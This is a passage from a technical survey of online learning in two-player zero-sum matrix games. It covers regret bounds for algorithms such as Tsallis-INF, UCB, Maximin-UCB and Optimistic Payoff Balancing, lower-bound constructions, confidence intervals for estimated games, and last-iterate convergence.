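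The logarithmic regret bound requires both players to use the algorithm. Maiti and colleagues showed that algorithms of this type can fall short of the game's value by order $\sqrt T$ against a hostile opponent, even in easy 2-by-2 games. Ito and colleagues proved that the logarithmic bound for self-play is the best possible up to constants. For any set of gaps up to 1/4, they constructed a game with those gaps in which every algorithm with reasonable regret in all games has regret of at least this order, even if it chooses both players' actions.

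Low regret also identifies the pure equilibrium, since players who rarely leave it must play it most of the time. After a number of rounds proportional to

$$\frac1g\Big(\sum_{i\ne i^*}\frac1{\Delta_i} + \sum_{j\ne j^*}\frac1{\Delta'_j}\Big),$$

where $g$ is the smallest gap, the most frequently played row and column are the equilibrium with probability at least 3/4. Repeating the procedure and taking the most common answer makes the probability of error as small as desired, although the players must know roughly how long each run has to be.

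This count is at most about $\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$ times as large as $H_1$. Maiti, Boczar and colleagues had found that Tsallis-INF did worse relative to $H_1$ as the smallest gap shrank, and their plot led Ito and colleagues to think the disadvantage might grow without limit. The formula predicts that it eventually shrinks, because a gap much smaller than the others dominates both counts and makes them nearly equal. With 1,024 actions, the disadvantage should peak when the smallest gap is about 1/32 of the others, but the earlier tests stopped at 1/8. In simulations with 256 actions, Ito and colleagues predicted a turning point at 1/17 and found it at 1/20, the closest value to 1/17 that they tried.

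### If the players see payoff vectors

Two cooperating players can learn much faster when they see noiseless payoff vectors. They can use optimistic Hedge, a version of multiplicative weights that counts the latest payoff vector twice, as a prediction of the next one. The prediction is good because the opponent changes its strategy slowly. Each player's regret stays below a constant times $\log(nm)$ however long they play, so the gap of their average play shrinks like $\log(nm)/T$. With 1,000 actions each, they need on the order of 1,400 rounds to reach a gap of 0.01, compared with 20 million for two players who see only noisy rewards. Both figures ignore constants, and the second also ignores logarithmic factors.

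Tsuchiya proved in November 2026 that this is nearly optimal for deterministic algorithms. Earlier lower bounds that grow with the number of actions applied only to particular algorithms. A deterministic algorithm always responds the same way to the same feedback, so Tsuchiya can run both players' algorithms and fill in the payoff matrix as they go. After the players choose their strategies, the construction changes the matrix without altering any earlier feedback. In the final matrix, one row earns 0 against every column, and one column limits every strategy the learner has used so far to −1/3. Each round therefore adds at least 1/3 to the sum of the players' regrets. But each round also rules out about half of the remaining candidates for this row and column, so the construction lasts only about $\log_2 \min(n,m)$ rounds. Tsuchiya found the final construction using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra,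 then revised it and verified the proofs.

The results cover several cases:

- For every $n$, $m$ and $T$, the two regrets add up to at least $\frac{1}{12}\min\{T, \log_2\min(n,m)\}$ in some game. This holds even if the players see each other's strategies and feedback. The gap of average play is therefore at least of order $\log\min(n,m)/T$ once $T$ exceeds $\log_2\min(n,m)$.
- If the players have different numbers of actions, the larger of the two regrets is at least of order $\sqrt{\log n \log m}$, provided that the smaller number isn't tiny compared with the larger one. Optimistic Hedge achieves this when each player knows how many actions the other has. The condition is necessary, because if one player has only two actions, some algorithms keep both regrets below 4 however many actions the other has.
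- An algorithm that must only output a good pair at the end needs at least $\frac{1}{48}\log_2\min(n,m)$ rounds to guarantee a gap of 1/6 or less.

The first two results do not limit how fast players can find an equilibrium if they ignore their regret on the way. In 2026, Karmarkar and colleagues found a method that reaches a gap of $\varepsilon$ in about $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ rounds of payoff vectors, up to logarithmic factors, compared with about $1/\varepsilon$ for optimistic Hedge. For a gap of one in a million, that is on the order of 10,000 rounds instead of a million. Kornowski and Shamir proved that deterministic algorithms can't do better in sufficiently large games. Whether randomised algorithms can beat Tsuchiya's regret bounds is an open problem, because the construction behind those bounds depends on knowing what the players will do.

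### Confidence intervals for an estimated game

*Policy Optimization and Statistical Inference for Online Contextual Matrix Games* (Xiang, Wang and Cai, 2026) introduces OnGameLearn, an algorithm that, unlike these methods, gives players a margin of error for a particular payoff. The players see each other's actions, and the payoff matrix depends on circumstances they both observe before each round. For two competing hotels, these might include how early a customer books and how long the stay is. Each entry of the matrix is a weighted sum of such features, and the players estimate the weights by least squares.

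In each round, the players solve the estimated game, with a small added term that makes its equilibrium unique, and explore every action with at least a small probability. Ordinary formulas for confidence intervals assume independent observations, but here past rewards determine which entries the players try next. Xiang and colleagues show that the formulas still work in the long run if the players' strategies settle down, which they prove when the true game has a unique equilibrium. The error of the estimate for entry $(i,j)$ is then approximately normal with variance

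$$\frac{\sigma_{ij}^2}{t\,x_i\,y_j},$$

where $\sigma_{ij}^2$ is the variance of the reward noise and $x_i$ and $y_j$ are the probabilities on which the players settle.

If the defender and the attacker settle on the equilibrium of the server game, they meet at server 1 in a ninth of the rounds and at server 2 in four ninths. After 10,000 rounds, the 95% interval for the catch rate is about ±0.028 at server 1 and ±0.014 at server 2. If the equilibrium doesn't use an action and exploration fades to zero, the variance in the formula is infinite, so the formula gives no interval for that action's payoffs.

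The results for the other two quantities, the equilibrium strategies and the value, are weaker. The estimated strategies converge to the set of equilibria, but without a margin of error. The estimate of the value has an error of order $1/\sqrt T$, provided that small changes in the payoffs don't change which actions the equilibrium uses. To compute this estimate, the players correct the value of each estimated game using the difference between the reward they received and the one they predicted, then average the corrected values. They give more weight to differences at entries that they play less often than the equilibrium would. Xiang and colleagues leave a confidence interval for the value to future work.

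Because of the exploration, the players' per-round duality gaps add up to order $\sqrt{nm}\,T^{3/4}$, up to logarithms, so while learning they are further from equilibrium on average than players whose gaps add up to order $\sqrt T$.

In 500 simulations of a 2-by-2 game over 10,000 rounds, the 95% intervals contained the true payoffs about 95% of the time. Xiang and colleagues also applied the algorithm to 2007 bookings at two hotels, where each hotel could charge more or less than its average rate. They estimated that at equilibrium one hotel gains about $29.40 per booking at the other's expense. The hotel data are a weak test of the method, because the researchers fitted a model to the bookings and then ran their simulations as if that model were true. They also assumed that one hotel's profit from a booking is the other's loss, although a hotel that misses a booking doesn't lose what its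 rival earns.

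## 2023 to 2026: from square-root to logarithmic regret against any opponent

If the learner sees the opponent's actions, the UCB algorithm of O'Donoghue and colleagues keeps its Nash regret to order $\sqrt T$, up to logarithmic factors, against every opponent. In a bandit problem, a learner can keep its regret on any fixed problem to order $\log T$. Maiti and colleagues asked whether a similar result holds for matrix games, with an algorithm whose Nash regret on each fixed matrix grows only like a power of $\log T$, whatever the opponent does. The constant may depend on the matrix but not on the opponent. As $T$ increases from a million to ten billion rounds, $\sqrt T$ grows from 1,000 to 100,000, while $(\log T)^2$ grows from about 190 to 530.

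No algorithm can guarantee logarithmic external regret against every opponent. Maiti and colleagues proved that in every 2-by-2 game whose only equilibrium mixes both actions, some opponent forces external regret of order $\sqrt T$ on any learner, even one who knows the matrix. They argued, in their case for Nash regret, that no self-interested opponent would do this, and a calculation for rock-paper-scissors supports them. Suppose the opponent plays rock a third of the time and paper two thirds. Paper and scissors are then equally good replies, and each earns the learner 1/3 per round. If the opponent shifts its probabilities by about $1/(16\sqrt T)$ in one direction or the other, one of the two replies becomes slightly better, and the learner cannot find out which in time. If the learner's external regret is otherwise at most $T/10$, the opponent can raise it to at least $\sqrt T/128$ in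 this way, but loses at least $7T/30$ to the learner. Over 10,000 rounds, the opponent loses at least 2,333 to guarantee a regret of about 0.78.

### Multiplicative weights drifts away from equilibrium

A learner with low external regret also has low Nash regret, so multiplicative weights is a natural candidate. Maiti and colleagues show that it fails on the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.75 & 0.25 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

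The game's value is 1/2. The learner secures it by playing row 1 two thirds of the time, which earns 1/2 against either column. The opponent's equilibrium strategy is to play the columns equally often, and against it both rows earn 1/2. A learner using multiplicative weights therefore plays each row half the time on average. This differs from the learner's equilibrium strategy, but it still earns 1/2 as long as the opponent keeps to its equilibrium strategy.

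Now let the opponent play column 1 with probability $1/2 + e$, where $e = 1/(100\sqrt T)$. Row 1 earns $1/2 + e/2$ and row 2 earns $1/2 - e$. A learner that still plays both rows equally earns $1/2 - e/4$ per round, so after $T$ rounds it is $\sqrt T/400$ short of the value. It cannot correct this, because a gap of order $1/\sqrt T$ between the rows takes more than $T$ rounds to detect. Even with the little the learner can detect, the proof shows that it plays row 2 at least 38% of the time, which leaves a shortfall of $0.0007\sqrt T$. (The printed constant is ten times larger because of an arithmetic slip.) This shortfall is less than 1 over a million rounds, but it grows like $\sqrt T$ even though the matrix stays the same.

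The argument covers every rule that uses only what each row would have earned, and not which column the opponent played. If such a rule splits its play differently between two equally good rows, it fails on another matrix with a different equilibrium.

### Estimated equilibria are always slightly off

A learner who estimates the matrix could avoid the drift by playing the equilibrium of its estimate in every round. But even if it sees a noisy copy of the whole matrix each round, its estimate of the equilibrium strategy is still off by about $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ rounds. An opponent who knows the matrix and always plays its best reply exploits that error every round, and the losses add up to order $\sqrt T$.

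Maiti and colleagues prove that the same thing happens to every method that ignores the opponent's actions. Their proof uses pairs of matrices such as

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1/2 - \varepsilon/4 & 1/4 + \varepsilon/4 \\ 1/4 - \varepsilon/4 & 1/2 + \varepsilon/4 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 1/2 + \varepsilon/4 & 1/4 - \varepsilon/4 \\ 1/4 + \varepsilon/4 & 1/2 - \varepsilon/4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

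Both games have the value 3/8, but the learner should play row 1 with probability $1/2+\varepsilon$ in the left game and $1/2-\varepsilon$ in the right one. If it plays row 1 at most half the time in the left game, its expected payoff against column 1 is at least $\varepsilon/4$ below the value. If it plays row 1 at least half the time in the right game, the same is true against column 2. When $\varepsilon$ is a small multiple of $1/\sqrt T$, $T$ noisy copies of the matrix are not enough for the learner to tell the games apart, so in one of them it loses order $1/\sqrt T$ per round in a large share of the rounds.

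The opponent's actions contain the information this learner lacks. To exploit the error, an opponent has to play column 1 in the left game and column 2 in the right one, and this reveals the direction in which the learner should move.

### UCB corrects itself too slowly

UCB uses the opponent's actions only to decide which matrix entry each reward belongs to. The server game is enough to show how a two-phase opponent defeats it. For the first half of the rounds, the attacker plays its equilibrium strategy, which lets the defender observe all four entries many times. After that, the attacker always plays its best reply.

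At equilibrium, the players reach the four entries of the payoff matrix at very different rates. After 500,000 of a million rounds, they have met at server 1 about 56,000 times and at server 2 about 222,000 times, and each of the two ways of choosing different servers has occurred about 111,000 times. As in the earlier UCB example, the unequal bonuses make the defender guard server 1 too rarely, with probability 0.326 instead of 0.333, even if every average is exactly right.

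In the second phase the attacker therefore goes to server 1 every day, and the defender falls about 0.005 short of the value per round. Each attack shrinks the bonuses in column 1, but the counts are so large that the defender's strategy barely moves. The bonuses balance again only after the counts in column 1 double, which takes about 170,000 rounds, and by then the defender has lost about 350. At longer horizons the initial error is smaller but lasts proportionally longer, so the total grows like $\sqrt{T\log T}$. Maiti and colleagues prove this rate for rewards without noise. In their proof, the attacker also punishes the defender during the first phase if the defender's probability of guarding server 1 leaves the range from 0.33 to 0.34.

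### Moving with the opponent

All three methods fail because the learner's strategy has a small error that the opponent can exploit for a long time. To fix this, Maiti and colleagues start the learner near the estimated equilibrium and, after every round, shift its strategy slightly towards the rows that do better against the column the opponent just played.

In the server game, let $x$ be the probability of guarding server 1 and let $\delta = x - 1/3$ be its error. Write $g$ for how much better row 1 does than row 2 against the attacker's action, which is $2/3$ for an attack on server 1 and $-1/3$ for an attack on server 2. The defender's expected reward minus the value is then exactly $\delta g$. After each attack, the defender adds $\eta g$ to $x$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Squaring the new error gives

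$$(\delta + \eta g)^2 = \delta^2 + 2\eta\,\delta g + \eta^2 g^2 ,$$

and adding this up over a stretch of rounds gives

$$\sum_t \delta_t g_t = \frac{\delta_{\text{end}}^2 - \delta_{\text{start}}^2}{2\eta} - \frac{\eta}{2}\sum_t g_t^2 .$$

The left side is the defender's total surplus over the value, so the defender's total shortfall is at most $\delta_{\text{start}}^2/(2\eta)$ plus the small last term, whatever the attacker does. If the defender has already seen $t_0$ rounds, its starting error is about $1/\sqrt{t_0}$. With $\eta = 1/t_0$, the shortfall over the next $t_0$ rounds is less than 1.

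For example, suppose that after 10,000 rounds the defender guards server 1 with probability 0.32. If it kept this probability, it would lose 0.009 per round to an attacker who always went to server 1, or 89 over the next 10,000 rounds. If it updates with $\eta = 1/10{,}000$, it reaches 1/3 after 200 attacks and has lost 0.9. If the attacker keeps going to server 1, the defender's probability rises past 1/3 and it starts to earn more than the value. The attacker can then switch to server 2, but the defender keeps the surplus it has earned and lowers its probability of guarding server 1 again.

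The defender has to use estimates of the payoffs $g$. These are off by about $1/\sqrt{t_0}$, and the error affects the loss only in proportion to $\delta$. If the algorithm keeps $x$ within an interval of about the same width around the estimated equilibrium, the loss is of order $1/t_0$ per round and again adds up to a constant. The interval has to be somewhat wider than that to contain the true equilibrium with high probability, which raises the loss to order $\log T$. The algorithm then re-estimates the matrix and repeats the procedure for twice as long. There are about $\log_2 T$ such stretches, so the total loss is of order $(\log T)^2$.

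Steps of order $1/T$ are just large enough to respond in time to an opponent who exploits an error of order $1/\sqrt T$. UCB's strategy moves by only about $T^{-3/2}$ per round, which is too slow. Multiplicative weights, with its usual steps of order $1/\sqrt T$, moves quickly but has nothing to keep it near the equilibrium.

### From whole matrices to single entries

The same idea works in games of any size if the learner sees the opponent's action and a noisy copy of the whole matrix after each round. Maiti and colleagues add an initial phase, in which the learner plays the equilibrium of its estimated matrix until confidence bounds show which rows and columns the true equilibrium uses. After that it plays only those rows, since even a small probability on a bad row would cost something in every round, and it adjusts their probabilities as in the server game. The leading term of its Nash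 regret is of order

$$\frac{k^2\, k!\,\big(\log (nmT)\big)^2}{|D|},$$

where $k$ is the number of rows in the equilibrium's support and $D$ generalises the quantity $a-b-c+d$ from 2-by-2 games. For $k = 10$, the factor $k^2\,k!$ is about 360 million. It comes from bounding the errors of estimated determinants term by term, and may not reflect any real difficulty. In simulations with equilibrium supports of 10 to 100 rows and up to ten million rounds, the algorithm's regret showed no such explosion. Against an opponent that always played its best reply, it grew more and more slowly, while the regret of multiplicative weights and of estimated equilibria approached $\sqrt T$ growth. All these test matrices were diagonal, with entries between 0.4 and 0.6, so they say little about badly conditioned games.

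Seeing only one entry per round is harder, because the opponent can keep a column hidden until the learner has settled on a strategy. For 2-by-2 games, Maiti and colleagues found a way to explore in which the opponent can hurt the learner only by revealing something. In the server game it could begin like this:

1. The defender guards each server half the time until it is confident which guard is better against one of the attacks. Say it learns that guarding server 2 is better against an attack there.
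2. It now always guards server 2. The best entry in any column is at least the value of the game, so each attack on server 2 earns the defender at least the value.
3. If the attacker goes to server 1 instead, the defender plays one round of half and half, which gives it a chance to observe either entry of that column.

The learner continues in this way, with strategies chosen so that one column is harmless and the other is informative, until it has estimated all four differences between neighbouring entries to within a constant factor. If it finds a pure equilibrium, it plays its part in it for the rest of the game. Otherwise it moves with the opponent as described above. Its Nash regret is at most of order

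$$\frac{\log T}{\Delta_{\min}^3} + \frac{(\log T)^2}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest difference between two entries in the same row or column. Maiti and colleagues simulated the server game for up to 100 million rounds against three opponents, including the one with two phases. At long horizons their algorithm lost less than UCB and Exp3 against each of them.

They could not extend the exploration method to larger games, where the learner has to adjust several probabilities at once using estimates of very different quality.

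### Competing with the best pure strategy

In early 2026, Ito and colleagues made progress on larger games by using a lower benchmark. Their pure-strategy maximin regret compares the learner's payoff with $v_{\text{pure}} = \max_i \min_j A_{ij}$, the most it could guarantee without randomising.

They first consider a learner with reward-only feedback who uses Tsallis-INF. Suppose the game has a pure equilibrium $(i^*, j^*)$ that is strict, meaning that either player would lose something by deviating alone. As before, let $\Delta_i$ be what the learner loses by switching to row $i$, and $\Delta'_j$ what the opponent loses by switching to column $j$. Against any opponent, the learner's regret is at most of order

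$$\frac{1}{\Delta'_{\min}} \sum_{i \ne i^*} \frac{\log T}{\Delta_i},$$

where $\Delta'_{\min}$ is the smallest of the opponent's gaps.

This is surprising, because earlier logarithmic bounds for Tsallis-INF needed either fixed reward distributions or an opponent who used the same algorithm. The proof counts the rounds in which the opponent leaves column $j^*$. If it never does, the learner faces an ordinary bandit problem and its regret is logarithmic. If it leaves $C$ times, the learner's external regret may rise by about $\sqrt{C \log T}$. But each departure also gives row $i^*$ at least $\Delta'_{\min}$ more than the value of the game, so the value benchmark falls at least $C\Delta'_{\min}$ behind the total payoff of row $i^*$. This gap grows faster with $C$ than the external regret does, so the most that the opponent can add to the learner's regret is of order $\log T/\Delta'_{\min}$,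 times the sum of the $1/\Delta_i$.

The constants are large, and Ito and colleagues did not try to reduce them. In a game with two rows and gaps of 1/2, the logarithmic bound is smaller than the general bound of $8\sqrt{nT}+2$ only after about 11 million rounds.

If $v_{\text{pure}}$ is below the value $v$, the regret is at most $16n/(v - v_{\text{pure}}) + 2$ however long the game lasts. This is because the learner's external regret grows like $\sqrt T$, while the cumulative gap between the value and the benchmark grows like $T$ and eventually exceeds it. Any algorithm with external regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$ has a bound of this kind. In the server game the bound is 146, which is uninformative because the benchmark is 0.

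### Maximin-UCB

With reward-and-action feedback, Ito and colleagues use an algorithm called Maximin-UCB. Like UCB, it adds a bonus to the average reward of each entry. The learner then plays the single row whose worst inflated entry is highest, instead of mixing. Let $\Delta_{ij} = v_{\text{pure}} - A_{ij}$ be the amount by which an entry falls short of the benchmark. The regret against any opponent is at most of order

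$$\sum_{i,j:\ \Delta_{ij} > 0} \left(\Delta_{ij} + \frac{\log T}{\Delta_{ij}}\right).$$

When the players hit an entry below the benchmark, the learner chose that row because all its inflated entries were at least $v_{\text{pure}}$, so this entry's bonus must still have been at least $\Delta_{ij}$. That can happen only about $6\log T/\Delta_{ij}^2$ times before the bonus is too small. Entries above the benchmark add no regret, so the learner doesn't need to learn them.

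Maximin-UCB is deterministic, so an opponent can predict it perfectly. If $v_{\text{pure}}$ is below the value of the game, such an opponent can limit the learner to $v_{\text{pure}}$ per round, and the learner's Nash regret then grows linearly in $T$. The algorithm therefore guarantees sublinear Nash regret only if the learner has a pure strategy that secures the value.

Neither algorithm is better in every game with a pure equilibrium. The table shows how the bounds grow in two games with a small number $\varepsilon$, along with the bound for Maiti and colleagues' 2-by-2 method.

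| Payoff matrix | Tsallis-INF | Maximin-UCB | Moving with the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & -\varepsilon \end{pmatrix}$ | $\log T$ | $\log T/\varepsilon$ | $(\log T)^2$ |
| $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \varepsilon \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$ | $\log T/\varepsilon$ | $\log T$ | $\log T/\varepsilon^3 + (\log T)^2/\varepsilon^2$ |

In the first game, Maximin-UCB needs many observations to establish that the entry $-\varepsilon$ is below 0. In the second, the opponent can mislead Tsallis-INF by leaving its equilibrium column, and it loses only $\varepsilon$ by doing so. A learner who sees the opponent's actions could use either algorithm, but nobody has yet found an algorithm that always matches the better of the two bounds.

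Ito and colleagues also extend both methods to games whose payoffs depend on short lists of features of the players' actions. In these games, the regret of their version of Maximin-UCB depends on the numbers of features, not the numbers of actions, which helps when the players have too many actions to list.

### What hidden actions cost

The bound for Tsallis-INF contains products $1/(\Delta_i \Delta'_{\min})$, while its bound in self-play contains only sums of $1/\Delta_i$ and $1/\Delta'_j$. If all gaps are 0.01 in a 2-by-2 game, that is 10,000 compared with 200. Ito and colleagues proved that a learner who sees only its own rewards cannot avoid the product. They consider the game

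$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \Delta' \\ -\Delta & 1-\Delta \end{pmatrix},$$

whose value is 0, and an opponent who plays column 2 with a probability slightly below $\Delta$. Row 2 gains so much in column 2 that it almost makes up for its losses in column 1. The two rows then differ by only about $13\Delta\Delta'$ on average, and the learner needs about $1/(\Delta\Delta')^2$ rounds to tell which is better. Up to that point it loses order $\Delta\Delta'$ per round, either in this game or in the one with the rows swapped, for a total of order $1/(\Delta\Delta')$. Once the learner could have found out, the opponent returns to column 1, where the learner can no longer win anything back.

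In a game with a pure equilibrium that is not strict, the damage has no limit. Ito and colleagues take the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with rewards of 1 or −1 drawn so that their averages match the entries. The value is 0, and the learner secures it by always playing row 1. The opponent plays column 2 with probability $1/\sqrt T$. Row 1 then earns 0 on average and row 2 earns $-1/\sqrt T$, a difference that nobody can detect from $T$ noisy rewards. In this game or in the one with the rows swapped, the learner's Nash regret is at least $\sqrt T/12$.

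A learner who sees the opponent's actions can ignore the rounds in which the opponent played column 1, since those rounds give no information about which row is better. In the remaining rounds the two rows' payoffs differ by 1, so a few dozen observations are enough to identify the better row. The Nash regret of Maximin-UCB in this game is at most about 120 over 100 million rounds, while a learner with reward-only feedback can be forced to lose at least 833.

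This proves that seeing the opponent's actions changes the rate for Nash regret. With reward-only feedback, no algorithm can guarantee Nash regret bounded by a power of $\log T$ on every fixed matrix, even if these two are the only possible matrices. Exp3 and Tsallis-INF already achieve regret of order $\sqrt T$, so in general a learner with reward-only feedback cannot improve on their rate.

### Optimistic Payoff Balancing

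In September 2026, Zhang showed that a learner with reward-and-action feedback can achieve Nash regret of at most $C(A)\,\big(\log (eT)\big)^2$ for every finite matrix $A$ and every $T$, where $C(A)$ depends only on the matrix. The bound holds against every opponent and covers games with several equilibria. The algorithm, Optimistic Payoff Balancing, doesn't need to know $T$ because it plays in runs of 2, 4, 16, 256, ... rounds, squaring the length each time and starting each run from scratch. Within a run of length $H$, it follows one plan until the number of observations of some entry of $A$ reaches $h$, $2h$, $4h$ and so on, then makes a new one, where $h$ is of order $(\log H)^2$.

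**Filling in the matrix.** The learner uses the average reward for every entry it has observed at least $h$ times, and assumes that every other entry is 1, the highest possible payoff. As with UCB, an opponent gains nothing by avoiding a column. If it later plays that column, each observation adds at most 2 to the learner's regret, and after $h$ observations the average replaces the assumption. Together, these errors add at most $2nmh$ to the regret. In the game with the unknown entry $r$, where Thompson sampling failed, the learner would keep assuming that $r = 1$ and stop playing row 2 once it had observed the −1 enough times.

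**Choosing a starting strategy.** Suppose the defender can guard server 1 in two equally good ways. It can then split its probability of 1/3 between them as it likes, and every split is optimal. The equilibrium of an estimated matrix would put nearly all of it on whichever guard happened to have the better average. That leaves the learner at the edge of the set of optimal strategies, with no room to move in some directions. Zhang takes a point in the interior. Among all strategies that are close to optimal for the estimated matrix, the learner picks the one that maximises

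$$\sum_i \log(\varepsilon + x_i) + \sum_j \log(\varepsilon + s_j(x)),$$

where $s_j(x)$ is roughly how much more than the value $x$ earns against column $j$, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that shrinks as runs get longer. The logarithms heavily penalise values near zero, so the solution gives every useful row a substantial probability and earns a clear surplus against every column where that is possible. The learner then drops the rows whose probability is still very small. It also notes which columns have almost no surplus, called the binding columns, since these are the only ones with which the opponent can hurt it.

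**Finding what can be adjusted.** At an optimal strategy, every binding column gives the same expected payoff, the value of the game. In the server game, this means $2x_1/3 = x_2/3$. Larger games have several such equations, and some follow from others. For example, if the attacker had a second way of attacking server 1 with the same catch rates, its equation would be redundant, but noise in the estimates could make it look independent. The learner therefore goes through the binding columns from the best observed to the worst, and accepts an equation only if it differs from every combination of those already accepted by more than estimation error could explain.

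**Moving with the opponent.** The accepted equations become the directions in which the learner adjusts its strategy. After $c$ observations the payoff uncertainty is $\sqrt{2\ell/c}$, with $\ell$ of order $\log H$, and the learner can push each equation out of balance by up to four times that amount. The true optimum lies within half that range, so the learner always has room to move past it and profit if the opponent keeps favouring some columns. After each round the learner takes a small step along each direction to raise its estimated payoff against the column just played. In the server game this is the method of Maiti and colleagues with steps of order $\ell/c$.

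In larger games, a wrong estimate of how a direction affects a column would push the strategy the wrong way every time the opponent played that column. So the learner shrinks each estimated effect toward zero by its margin of error, and sets it to zero if the margin is larger. A column then never causes a move in a direction that has no real effect on it.

In the proof, estimation errors add to the learner's regret, most of all when the opponent often plays poorly observed columns that affect some direction. If the opponent does this for long, either the number of observations of some entry soon doubles and the learner makes a new plan with better estimates, or the opponent's play is lopsided in that direction and the learner's moves earn a surplus. Zhang shows that once $H$ is large enough, the surplus outweighs the part of the regret that grows with this imbalance, leaving regret of order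 $\log H$ for each plan. For a given matrix size, the learner makes order $\log H$ plans, because each entry can trigger a new one only when its count doubles, so the total regret is of order $(\log H)^2$. In the server game, a run of 4.3 billion rounds contains at most 73 plans.

### How long the guarantee takes to set in

Zhang gives no formula for $C(A)$, whereas the bounds for 2-by-2 games are explicit. The main argument of the proof works only for runs longer than a threshold that depends on the matrix. For shorter runs, Zhang chooses $C(A)$ large enough to cover the maximum loss of 2 in every round.

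The threshold can be very high even in an easy game. In the server game, $\varepsilon = 1/\sqrt{\log(256(H+1)^4)}$, which is still 0.10 in the run of 4.3 billion rounds. The set of strategies that count as close to optimal is then so wide that its centre is to guard server 1 with probability 0.53. At that strategy, attacks on server 1 seem to leave the defender a comfortable surplus, so the algorithm doesn't count column 1 as binding. With only one binding column, the algorithm has no equation to adjust, so the defender plays 0.53 until the next plan, which is the same. An attacker who has first let the defender observe every entry about 18,000 times can attack server 2 for the rest of the run and keep the defender's payoff about 0.065 per round below the value. Exp3 guarantees an average shortfall of at most 0.00005 over the same number of rounds.

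The next run, of $2^{64}$ rounds, has the same problem. The learner starts adjusting to the opponent only in the run after that, which begins after about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ rounds. The theorem still holds, because it concerns the rate at which regret eventually grows. A smaller $\varepsilon$ would let the adjustments begin much earlier, but the learner would need more observations of each entry before using its average, a hundred times as many if $\varepsilon$ were ten times smaller. Zhang reports no experiments, so it is unknown how well a tuned version would play.

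If the opponent has only one column and two rows differ by $\Delta$, the game is a bandit problem, where regret must be at least of order $\log T/\Delta$. $C(A)$ must therefore grow without limit as the matrix approaches a tie. Nobody has determined how small the constant could be, even for 2-by-2 games. Maiti and colleagues point out that proving a lower bound on the constant would require a good description of how a hostile opponent should behave on each matrix.

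They also ask whether one algorithm can achieve both Nash regret that grows like a power of $\log T$ and external regret of order $\sqrt T$. Such a learner would be safe against a strong opponent and would still exploit a weak one. Optimistic Payoff Balancing has no such guarantee. Even once its adjustments work as intended, a defender using it would guard server 1 only slightly more than a third of the time against an attacker who always attacks that server.

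## 2023 to 2026: convergence of current play when actions are hidden

If two players have low external regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium, but an informed opponent may still be able to exploit either of them in any given round. For example, in matching pennies, where the learner wins if the coins match, the only equilibrium is for both players to show heads half the time. If the learner shows heads with probability $p$ and the opponent with probability $q$, the duality gap is $2|p-\tfrac12| + 2|q-\tfrac12|$.

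Suppose both players use multiplicative weights with payoff-vector feedback and a step size of 1/2. The learner starts by playing heads with probability $p = 0.7$, and the opponent with probability $q = 0.5$. In round 1 heads and tails earn the learner the same, so $p$ stays at 0.7. The opponent would earn −0.4 from heads and 0.4 from tails, so it lowers $q$ to 0.40. Tails is now better for the learner, so it lowers $p$ to 0.66 after round 2, and both players keep adjusting to each other.

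| Round | Learner shows heads | Opponent shows heads | Duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.15 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 0.64 | 0.92 | 1.11 |
| 17 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 1.00 |

After 16 rounds the average strategies are 0.505 and 0.573, and the gap is only 0.16. But in round 17 the learner shows heads 96% of the time, and an opponent who knew this could win 0.92 per round by showing tails.

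Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't reverse it. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies the limit of very small steps for a family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. When some equilibrium gives every action positive probability, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. This holds even if the two players use different rules from the family.

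### Pulling play towards uniform

In 2023, Cai, Luo and colleagues proved the first finite rate of last-iterate convergence for players with reward-only feedback, in *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback*. If both players run the same algorithm, then with high probability the gap is of order $\sqrt n\, t^{-1/8}$, up to logarithmic factors, in all rounds $t$ at once. The players don't communicate or share random numbers.

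The algorithm is a variant of Exp3. In round $t$ the learner does the following:

1. It draws a row from its strategy $x_t$ and receives a reward $r$ between 0 and 1.
2. It estimates the loss of the row it played as $(1-r)/(x_{t,i} + \beta_t)$ and the loss of every other row as 0.
3. It raises each probability to the power $1 - \eta_t\varepsilon_t$, multiplies it by $e^{-\eta_t \times \text{estimated loss}}$ and rescales, keeping every probability at least $1/(nt^2)$.

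The parameters shrink over time, with $\eta_t = t^{-5/8}$, $\beta_t = t^{-3/8}$ and $\varepsilon_t = t^{-1/8}$.

The power in step 3 stops the cycling. It brings the probabilities slightly closer together every round, as if the learner earned a bonus, called a regulariser, of $\varepsilon_t$ times the entropy of its strategy. Entropy measures how evenly the strategy mixes. In matching pennies with payoff vectors, if two players close to equilibrium use plain multiplicative weights with step size $\eta$, their distance from equilibrium grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$ each round, which is 1.12 for $\eta = 1/2$. With the power, the factor is $\sqrt{(1-\eta\varepsilon)^2 + \eta^2}$, which is 0.90 for $\eta = \varepsilon = 1/2$. The factor is below 1 exactly when $\eta$ is less than $2\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon^2)$.

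The pull makes the players converge to the equilibrium of a slightly different game. In the server game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the defender would end up guarding server 1 with probability 0.418 and the attacker would end up attacking it with probability 0.300, instead of 1/3 each. The duality gap at those strategies is 0.039, and halving $\varepsilon$ reduces it to 0.022. To approach the original equilibrium, the players have to let $\varepsilon_t$ fall, and on the schedule above it reaches 0.1 only after 100 million rounds.

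The players can't let the regularisation strength $\varepsilon_t$ fall much faster than $t^{-1/8}$, because weaker regularisation makes them follow the regularised game's moving equilibrium less closely. Each round removes a fraction $\eta_t\varepsilon_t = t^{-3/4}$ of their Kullback–Leibler divergence from that equilibrium, while the equilibrium's movement adds about $1/t$. The two effects balance at a divergence of about $t^{-1/4}$. The gap is at most of the order of the square root of the divergence plus $\varepsilon_t$, and both are $t^{-1/8}$.

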